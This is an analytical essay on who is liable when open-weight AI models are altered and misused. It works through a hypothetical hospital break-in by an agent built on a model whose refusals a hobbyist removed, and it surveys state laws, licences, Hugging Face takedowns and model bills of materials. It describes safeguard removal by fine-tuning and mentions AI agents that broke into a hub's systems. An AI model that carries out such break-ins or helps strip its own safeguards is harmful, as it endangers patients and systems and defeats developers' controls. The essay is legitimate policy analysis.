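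Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. Publishing a capable model arguably creates such a risk, but judges sometimes decline to recognise a duty for policy reasons. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The court reasoned that the number of possible claimants was very large and that several other parties stood between the makers and the shooters. Both points also apply to developers of open-weight models.

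If there is a duty, the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a round of testing costs $200,000 and would lead to changes that cut the chance of an attack that does $50 million in damage from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $500,000 in damage on average, so a careful developer would pay for it.

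The formula is harder to apply to refusals. Hossain and colleagues defeated the safeguards of every model they tested, so a developer is not careless merely because someone removed its model's safeguards. The hospital would have to identify something else the developer should have done, such as testing a copy with the safeguards removed, leaving hacking exercises out of the training, or keeping the weights private. Keeping the weights private would have prevented the alteration, but the burden of doing so includes losing all the useful work that open weights make possible.

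Foreseeability is the easiest part of the hospital's case. The developer only needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not this particular hobbyist or attack. It is plainly foreseeable that someone would remove the model's refusals. Whether the developer could also have foreseen a successful break-in depends on how good the model was at hacking when released.

The hardest issue is whether other people's later acts free the developer from liability. Lawyers call an act that does so a superseding cause, and a deliberate crime often qualifies. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, a crime does not qualify if its likelihood is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open can still be liable for a burglary.

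Cases about factory machines are the closest analogy to removing a model's refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible when a third party destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". New Jersey's highest court was less protective of manufacturers in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), treating the foreseeability of an alteration as relevant to liability.

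Even New York makes exceptions. Under *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard, a manufacturer may be liable if it purposely made the product usable without the safety feature. Under *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. The hospital would compare the model to the forklift, since the model works just as well without refusals and the developer invites people to change it. The developer would answer that it never meant anyone to use the model without refusals, and that all open weights can be altered.

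The best argument for holding the developer liable is that one of the main risks of releasing weights is that people will remove the model's refusals. The developer knows this will happen, and only it can act before the release becomes irreversible. If later wrongdoing by others always relieved the developer of liability, it would never be liable for the decision that made that wrongdoing possible.

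However, three independent choices came between the release and the break-in. The hobbyist removed the refusals, the startup sold an agent without adequate controls of its own, and the customer committed a crime. The refusals worked when the developer published the model. The hospital would also have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the developer's carelessness, which is difficult if similar models were freely available.

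In the example, the developer has the stronger case. Its case would be weaker with a model like GLM-5.3, because the hospital could then object to the model in the form the developer released.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not settle how far a developer is liable for harm from a model that someone else modified.

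A pending case may clarify what courts expect of developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the suit as a test of whether existing laws can hold companies accountable for their models and agents after the fact. But OpenAI was running its own agents, so the court may not need to consider a downstream modifier. Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers could clarify how liability law applies to modifiers instead of regulating them directly, though they warn that this may not be enough.

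### What state AI laws do about altered copies

In 2024, California came close to making developers responsible for modified copies of their models. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

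Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. The original developer also remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case whoever did the fine-tuning became the developer of a new model. The hobbyist's fine-tuning used about 70 million times fewer operations than that, so even if the original model had been large enough for the bill to cover, its developer would have remained responsible for the fine-tuned copy.

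This rule was clearer than the AI Act's, under which lawyers have to infer who is responsible below the threshold. It was also more demanding for open-weight developers, who would have had to consider what others might do to their models. They could still have complied with the bill's shutdown requirement, which covered only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest and most expensive models rather than the riskiest uses.

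SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no comparable rule on derivatives. It mainly requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about risks and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The operations count includes later fine-tuning, but a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing power themselves. Someone who modifies another company's frontier model using little computing power therefore has no duties under the Act.

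SB 53 covers open-weight releases by frontier developers, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A developer must publish a report before it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but this requirement doesn't apply when others modify its model. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A victim suing for negligence could still cite a developer's failure to keep a promise in its published framework as evidence of carelessness.

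New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with derivatives more directly. It covered some models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if this cost more than $5 million. It also counted harm that another person inflicted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought most of the Act into line with SB 53.

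Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audit requirement would not apply to hobbyists or small startups.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems and shift some liability to modifiers. A company that deploys a system could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This would suit a claim against a startup that alters a model and sells the result, but it fits less well when a hobbyist makes the change and never runs a service.

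### Whose release is it?

Before a court can hold a company liable for releasing a model, it has to decide who released it. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is a rare ruling on this question, but the High Court of Justice was applying English law to trade mark and copyright claims, not safety claims.

Stability AI gave university researchers the computing power to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Stability AI announced the launch on its website and linked to the download pages. But the researchers' group, CompVis, published the weights on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages, under a licence that named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners.

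Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for releasing those copies. Getty had argued that Stability released the model as its own product, and pointed to emails in which Stability's chief executive wrote about "our" model. The judge read this as the language of collaborators and treated the links as information about where to find the files. Under the intellectual property statutes in the case, funding, commissioning or even procuring the release would not have made Stability directly liable. Stability was responsible for the versions it offered through its own online services, and nobody disputed its responsibility for later versions, such as the one it published on its own pages with its name in the licence.

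On this reasoning, a company could pay for a model, promote it and still avoid direct liability by letting a partner upload the files. The ruling leaves open whether such a company could be jointly liable, because Getty expressly chose not to argue that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. A negligence claim could also focus on a company's own carelessness in supporting a risky release. Getty has permission to appeal on a different issue, secondary copyright infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, which was due in November 2026.

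The judgment also contains the kind of evidence a negligence claimant would look for. Two weeks before the public launch, a person who was apparently a Hugging Face engineer warned in a group chat that someone might take the open model without its safeguards, produce "horrible things" and present them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He suggested giving the open model a different name from the commercial service. The judge considered the message only as evidence of who controlled the release. In a safety case, it could help prove that the people involved had foreseen the misuse.

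In the hospital example, attribution is simple because the developer published the original under its own name and the hobbyist uploaded the altered copy. The developer could fairly deny releasing that copy, but it would still have to defend its decision to release the original.

### Who could sue over the break-in?

Suppose the attack shuts down the hospital's computers and delays an operation, leaving a patient permanently injured. The startup first offered its agent for sale after 9 December 2026.

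If this happens in the EU, the patient's best claim is against the startup, and the main dispute would be whether the agent was defective. The patient could argue that the public, including people who never bought the product, is entitled to expect an agent not to break into hospitals on request. The directive's recitals mention a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. The startup would answer that criminal use does not make a product defective, whether the product is an agent or a kitchen knife. The recitals give this some support, because their examples of foreseeable misuse are mild, such as a machine operator losing concentration. But unlike a knife, the agent plans and carries out much of the attack itself, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

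If the court did find a defect, the startup could not reduce its liability by blaming the customer, because a third party's contribution does not count against the victim. Once the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the startup to disclose its logs and test records, and must presume a defect if the startup refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Courts also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, but the patient probably could not rely on this presumption, because neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act clearly required this agent to refuse.

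The hospital has no claim of its own under the directive, so it would have to prove fault under national law. But if it or its insurer compensated the patient, national law might let the payer take over the patient's claim against the startup.

In the United States, the hospital could sue the customer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The hospital could not use that law against the developer for making a model that was easy to alter, because it expressly bars claims for negligently designed software. To win a negligence claim against the startup, the hospital would have to prove that a reasonable company would have kept the refusals or restricted the agent's tools, and that this would probably have stopped the attack. It would also have to show that its losses qualify, because many states do not compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases,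 though that limit would not apply to the patient's injury.

| Possible defendant | Injured patient in the EU | Hospital in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fault-based claim under national law | Strong claim under the hacking law, if the customer can be found and can pay |
| Startup | Product claim without proof of fault, if the agent was defective | Negligence claim, if it was careless and the losses qualify |
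| Hobbyist | No product claim, because the upload was not commercial | Negligence claim, weakened by the choices of the startup and the customer |
| Developer | Possible claim as maker of a component, but it will argue that the defect arose after release | Negligence claim, with all the later acts as a defence |
| Hub | Probably no product claim, because it was not selling to consumers | Likely to rely on Section 230, which protects websites from many claims over other people's content |

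If the developer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim from whoever imported the product or from the developer's authorised representative. There may be no importer or representative for weights that anyone can download. If nobody liable can pay, the directive allows but does not require EU countries to compensate the patient through a scheme, preferably one not funded by taxpayers.

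## What can licences and model hubs enforce?

Liability law applies once someone has been hurt. The licence that a developer attaches to its weights and the content policy of the hub that hosts them are private rules that apply earlier. The licence in the hospital example forbids illegal use, so the customer broke it, if it bound the customer at all. The hobbyist may not have broken it, because removing a model's refusals is not normally a crime. The hub could have deleted the hobbyist's copy without going to court, but under rules like Hugging Face's it would have had little reason to unless the hobbyist had advertised the copy for hacking.

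### How a licence tries to bind strangers

A licence gives people permission to use a work on certain conditions. Copyright law otherwise forbids copying, so a person who breaks the conditions can lose that permission and infringe the copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software.

Developers who want to restrict how people use a model usually add an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. To reach people who get the model from someone else, they also require anyone who shares it to pass the terms on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes such a clause from the licence for Google's Gemma models. A termination clause lets the developer withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the terms. Under Meta's Llama licence, anyone who loses permission must stop using the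 model and delete it.

Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, were written for ordinary software and have no list of forbidden uses.

| | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Gemma licence (use-restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| Can others modify and republish the model? | Yes | Yes, on conditions |
| Which uses does it forbid? | None | A list, including making sexually explicit content |
| What must a modifier pass on? | The licence text, existing notices and a note of which files changed | A copy of the whole agreement, including the restrictions |
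| Can the developer end the permission because of harmful use? | No | Yes, if the use breaks the terms |

Most popular models come without restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, and only 21% had an acceptable-use policy.

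Some developers release models under permissive licences but try to restrict their use through a separate policy. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba releases most of them under Apache 2.0, but it has also published a usage policy that neither the licences nor the model cards mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy is binding, since the licence has already granted broad rights with no limits on use.

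Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence, which noze's *GLM-5.3* describes as close to MIT apart from one clause with a $10 billion threshold. Someone who removes the model's refusals and offers the result to hackers therefore probably breaks none of Z.ai's terms.

Developers can have good reasons for choosing a permissive licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. A developer that imposes a broad restriction could also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption.

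### How often the terms disappear

Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 320,065 links between a parent model and a modified version. In about 15% of these pairs, the modified version had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. When Gemma's licence was replaced, for example, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, although neither contains the restrictions that Gemma's terms require people to pass on.

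The 15% figure includes harmless changes, such as a switch from one permissive licence to another, so it is not a rate of violations. It may also understate the problem, because over 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive, and models under those licences had no restrictions to lose. Among models that had restrictions, the share of copies that dropped them could be much higher. The links between models also come from what uploaders declare, so the data omit models whose uploaders hid their origin.

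Licence restrictions disappear more often when programmers build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 362,424 links between Hugging Face models and software projects on GitHub. They judged that 35.5% of these links broke the terms of the model's licence. When a model had an AI-specific licence, which often restricts use, only 0.4% of projects kept that type of licence.

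*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a survival rate of 4.2% in a different sample, which included only models whose makers had declared their training data. One of these models was StarCoder, which writes code. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's AI-specific licence.

The researchers compared types of licence automatically, so neither study shows that 35.5% of projects would lose in court. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The violation rate fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules from an EU licensing tool, which do not cover AI-specific terms. Much of the problem looks like carelessness. The Jewitt team's software could suggest a suitable alternative licence for 86% of the conflicts in applications, so most of the programmers could have complied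 by choosing one.

If the hobbyist in the hospital example had relabelled the altered model as MIT-licensed, the startup would never have seen the ban on illegal use. This would have made little difference to the customer, since breaking into a hospital is a crime whatever the licence says. Losing the licence terms would matter more if they went beyond the law, for instance by requiring anyone who builds an agent on the model to keep logs or add a filter.

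### Who can enforce a breach?

Normally only the developer can enforce its licence. The hospital is not a party to it and cannot sue the hobbyist for breaking it.

The developer would first have to show that the licence is binding. Copyright requires a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets the weights. Chae and colleagues therefore think weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the point. If weights don't qualify, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it.

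A developer can get that agreement by making people accept the terms before they download, as Srikumar and colleagues suggest. But this works only for people who download from the developer. The startup got its copy from the hobbyist's page and may never have visited the developer's. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them.

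To enforce even a binding licence, the developer would have to discover the breach, identify a modifier who may be using a pseudonym, and pay for a lawsuit that is unlikely to recover much money. No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's safeguards.

The closest thing to enforcement has come from a hub. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Hugging Face staff said the model served political purposes, which broke the licence of a component it was built on. The hub was enforcing somebody else's licence, and it did so inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

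### What Hugging Face forbids

A hub is in a stronger position than a developer because it controls the files on its own servers. It can remove a model whether or not anyone holds copyright in the weights.

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the text archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans non-consensual sexual content, any sexual content involving minors, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

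Before uploading a model to Hugging Face, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that the company can remove files and suspend accounts. Uploaders who disagree with such a decision can complain to the company or go to an independent dispute body.

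This policy's rule on exploitation and terror material concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, while its rule on unauthorised access depends on what the content was designed for. A model without refusals will help with hacking, but it will also answer medical questions and write crime fiction, so its uploader can plausibly deny having designed it for that purpose. The ban on generating malicious code might cover more, but read literally it would also cover many ordinary coding models.

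### The GLM-5.3 takedown

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, under a name that did not mention attacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, and other accounts offered altered models explicitly for offensive security. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

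The company may have been applying its rule about purpose, and the first model's name may have revealed its purpose. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. But this would not explain why models openly advertised for offensive uses also stayed up. The company may not have reviewed them, since the hub hosts more than 3 million models.

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that models without refusals were "certainly problematic". He had earlier warned that frontier capability was now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

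Hugging Face's own experience shows why defenders might want such models. After AI agents broke into its systems in July, its staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

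This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for letting anyone download a model advertised for attacks. The hub could require uploaders to restrict such models to users with a verified identity or employer. That would slow honest researchers and not stop a vetted user from leaking a copy, but it would fit the stated purpose of security testing better than open downloads do.

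In September, the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the model hub Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that Hugging Face will remain an open platform for models from every developer, and says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation. He announces no change to the hub's content policy.

Nvidia could afford more reviewers, and a victim who found a valid legal claim against the hub would have a richer company to sue. But Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and contributes the most models to the hub, so it has commercial reasons to keep uploading easy.

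### Models of real people

Deepfake models are easier to judge than uncensored text models because it is often clear what they are for. Someone fine-tunes an image generator on photographs of a particular person, and the resulting model can produce new pictures of them.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the largest known transfer of such models. They came from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where people used them to create non-consensual pornography. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy them to Hugging Face.

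The count covers models of real people but does not show how many were used for pornography. More direct evidence comes from Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the hub's own rules. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) also reports that the group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards. Regulators in the EU and UK have begun to look into the matter.

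Hugging Face is failing to enforce its own content rules against these models. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent is a central principle of those rules, and the file names alone often show that a model breaks them, so Hugging Face can't defend these models by calling its policy ambiguous.

### What the law asks of hubs

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content that users upload, as long as the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. Hosts must let people report illegal content and must tell uploaders why their content was removed, but governments cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store.

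The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to define what is illegal. No EU law clearly makes it illegal to publish a text model without refusals, so a hub could probably leave the hobbyist's copy up even after the hospital complained. However, the AI Act now bans systems that generate sexual deepfakes. If courts apply that ban to model files, a hub that ignored a report about such a model would risk losing its protection from liability.

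In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hub would argue that uploaded weights are such information. This argument would be weaker if the hub also ran the model for visitors, because the harmful output would then come partly from its own service. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

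Laws on abusive images mostly target the images themselves. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. After an image is deleted, the model that made it can still produce another in seconds. The British government proposed a more direct approach in 2025, which would make it an offence to possess, make or distribute AI tools designed to create images of child sexual abuse.

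Hugging Face's rule on exploitation and terror material probably reflects Australia's online safety standards, which cover platforms that distribute AI models. The Australian regulator, eSafety, still warns in its publication *Hugging Face* of reports that users have uploaded models that can make non-consensual material.

### Does removal only move the files?

Thousands of models banned from Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face, a larger site, which supports the objection that takedowns achieve little. This happened partly because Civitai had announced the ban in advance. Removing files without warning would give people less time to copy them, but it would give honest uploaders less chance to object. Hubs could also share lists of removed files, but a search for exact matches would miss any file with even a small edit.

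Removing a model from a hub can still reduce its use, even if the model moves to another site. Bengio and colleagues see value in removal because some people who would download a model from a familiar page will not search for it elsewhere. The effect is larger when the model is harder to recreate. Small text models are poor targets for takedowns because free tools can strip out their refusals automatically. Altering GLM-5.3 costs more, so a ready-made copy saves an attacker more work.

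Taking down uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 would protect people much better if the original, which is available on the same hub, reliably refused harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues showed that its safeguards are weak, so an attacker who cannot find an uncensored copy can often use the official one. The case for removing deepfake models is stronger, because a general image generator does not come with a detailed likeness of a private person. Even if somebody reposts a deepfake model elsewhere, removing it from the hub makes it harder for the depicted person's classmates or colleagues to find.

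## Can a bill of materials trace a modified model?

A hub that wants to apply its rules to a modified model, or a startup that wants to test one properly, needs to know where the model came from and how it was changed. Software companies have a similar problem with the many components in their products, so they use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of those components. Newer versions also cover AI models. In the hospital example, such a record could show that the hobbyist's model descends from the developer's and no longer refuses harmful requests. But the hobbyist would have to write the record, and anyone using it would have to trust the hobbyist on several of its entries.

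### What an SBOM is for

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to keep logs. Many companies then spent weeks working out which of their products contained Log4j. An SBOM lists the components in a product, so a company that has one for each of its products can search them for the flawed component.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in 13 other countries, sets out what an SBOM should contain. The list should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and a code that identifies the exact file, and show how the components depend on each other. Whoever compiles the list should state what they don't know. If a company searches a complete list for a component with a newly reported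 flaw and doesn't find it, the company can conclude that the flaw does not affect its product.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must list at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components a product uses directly, but it need not list the components inside those. Manufacturers keep the SBOM in their technical documentation for the authorities and do not have to publish it. The startup would need one for the installed version of its agent, though its customers might never see it, and the hobbyist would not need one.

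### Why an ordinary list misses the change

If model weights are not software, the startup's SBOM could satisfy the Act without mentioning the model. CISA's guidance also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. The SBOM might then list the exact version of the program that runs the model but omit the 140 gigabytes of weights that determine what the agent does.

Listing the hobbyist's model would help only a little. Companies match an SBOM against databases of known flaws by component name and version, so a warning about the developer's original would not match the altered copy, which has a new name. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter's base model fits that definition because the adapter does nothing without it. Read literally, though, the definition excludes the original of a full altered copy, because the copy runs without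 it.

An SBOM also lists a product's components but doesn't describe how the product behaves. An engineer can usually tell from an ordinary component's version number whether it includes a particular fix. But two copies of a model can have the same size and structure and differ only in their weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which copy still refuses harmful requests.

### What the AI versions add

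CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover AI models and the data behind them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for both.

CycloneDX calls its version a machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model. A section for ancestors gives the base model's name and version number and links to that model's own record. Other fields cover the training data, test results, known limitations and possible misuse. The sample does not identify the exact base model file, so if the publisher replaced that file without changing the version number, a reader could not tell which file the modifier had used.

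SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields, called profiles, for AI systems and datasets. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require each AI package to have one declared licence and one concluded licence, which is the licence that the record's author believes applies. They do not require the record to include a parent model or a safety test. A modifier can mention fine-tuning in a field about training, but SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* defines that field as free text, which software cannot easily search or compare.

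The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) went further in May by publishing voluntary minimum elements for AI SBOMs, building on the outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The elements include a model's producer, licence, training methods, file code and lineage (the models it descends from). They also include "largely derived from" as a relationship to record, which closes the gap in CISA's definition.

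The G7 list has no element for comparing a model's safety before and after a change. The closest entry is for security metrics, such as how well a system resists manipulation by outsiders. The working group considered adding a separate element for an AI system's degree of autonomy but decided against it, noting that countries might address autonomy through safety requirements instead. The list is a cybersecurity document and, like the Cyber Resilience Act, deals more with attacks on AI systems than with attacks that use them.

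### A record for the hobbyist's model

A good record for the modified model in the hospital example would fit on one page. The names and figures below are invented, and the file codes are shortened.

| Field | Entry | What the startup could check |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unlocked-70B, version 1.0 | Nothing, since the uploader chooses the name |
| File hash | 4be1…90c7 | Whether its download matches |
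| Parent model | Original-70B, version 2.1 | Nothing from the record alone |
| Parent's file hash | a93f…17d2 | Whether the developer published a file with this hash, but not whether the hobbyist used it |
| Method of change | Fine-tuning on one million tokens to remove refusals | Very little, unless it repeats the training |
| Dataset | 2,000 harmful requests with compliant answers | The contents, if the hobbyist published them |
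| Licence | The developer's licence, including its ban on illegal use | Whether the terms match those on the developer's page |
| Safety test before the change | Refused 480 of 500 harmful requests | The result, by running the same test on the original |
| Safety test after the change | Refused 10 of 500 harmful requests | The result, by running the same test on the altered copy |
| Signer | The hobbyist's pseudonymous account | Whether the signature is valid |

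Neither format requires the two test results, although they matter most to the startup because they show that it cannot rely on the model to refuse an attacker's requests and has to add its own controls. They are also among the easiest entries to check, provided the hobbyist names a public test.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A forger would need roughly 2²⁵⁶ attempts to make a second file with the same hash, which is far beyond any computer. If the hash of the startup's download matches the one in the record, the startup has the file that the record describes.

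A hash does not measure similarity. The hobbyist's copy has a hash unrelated to the original's, and so does a harmless quantised version. The parent's hash in the record identifies the file the hobbyist claims to have started from, but anyone can copy that hash from the developer's page.

A digital signature links a model's files to the person or organisation that signed them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common standard for signing models. A program calculates the hash of every file in the release, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes. It then signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the list. If someone has altered a file or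 the list since the signing, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that whoever controls a particular key vouched for these exact files. How much that reveals about the signer depends on what connects the key to a real person or company. IBM, which signs its open-weight Granite models as an experimental feature, asks users to confirm that the signature belongs to a specific IBM email address. But the standard also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, so the hobbyist could sign under a pseudonym. The startup could still confirm that two models came from the same signer.

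The signer may not have made the model, either. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Its example is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Nvidia, not Meta, vouches for that copy by signing it.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is safe or that its stated parent is the real one. CISA similarly says that a signature on an SBOM confirms who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but that its accuracy and completeness need separate checks. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, observes that CycloneDX and SPDX record lineage without cryptographic verification. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore, the project behind a widely used signing tool, calls trusted provenance for machine learning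 "a future step". Maruseac and colleagues plan to let signers include details such as the sources of the training data. This would stop other people from altering those details, but the details could still have been false when they were signed.

Hashes can establish a model's parent in some simple cases. If the hobbyist had published an adapter instead of a full copy, the startup could have downloaded the original from the developer, checked its hash and added the adapter itself, so it would have known exactly which base model it was running. The startup can sometimes check a quantised copy too, by repeating the conversion with the same tool and settings and comparing the results. Fine-tuning is harder to verify this way because repeating the training on different hardware often gives slightly different weights, and therefore a different hash.

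### How complete are the records on Hugging Face?

Many models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, lack basic information about their origins. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1.92 million models listed there in August 2025. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, so the first figure doesn't show how many modified models omit their parent. The dataset figure is better evidence of missing information, because every model has training data.

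Uploaders sometimes name the parent in the text of the model card instead. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) looked for parent names in the cards of 2,055 modified models with known parents, nearly all of them fine-tuned. The benchmark's makers had already removed the metadata field for the base model. A simple program that picked out the model names in each card found the right parent for 54.3% of the models, almost always as the first name mentioned. For the rest, a reader would have had trouble identifying the parent from the card's text alone.

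The field naming a model's parent can be filled in and still be useless for tracing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to discard stated parents that were generic names or folders on someone's computer. Some models listed themselves as their parent, which can happen innocently when a person fine-tunes a model a second time and uploads the result under the same name.

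*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest study of AI SBOMs. It used a tool from the security project OWASP to generate records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and to score each record for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and none scored above 69.

| Information | Share of records that included it |
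|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training data | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |

Some of the gaps may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe of so many model cards. More importantly for modified models, the study's fields do not include the parent model, so a model could get full marks without any indication of what it was derived from.

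### Who benefits from the record?

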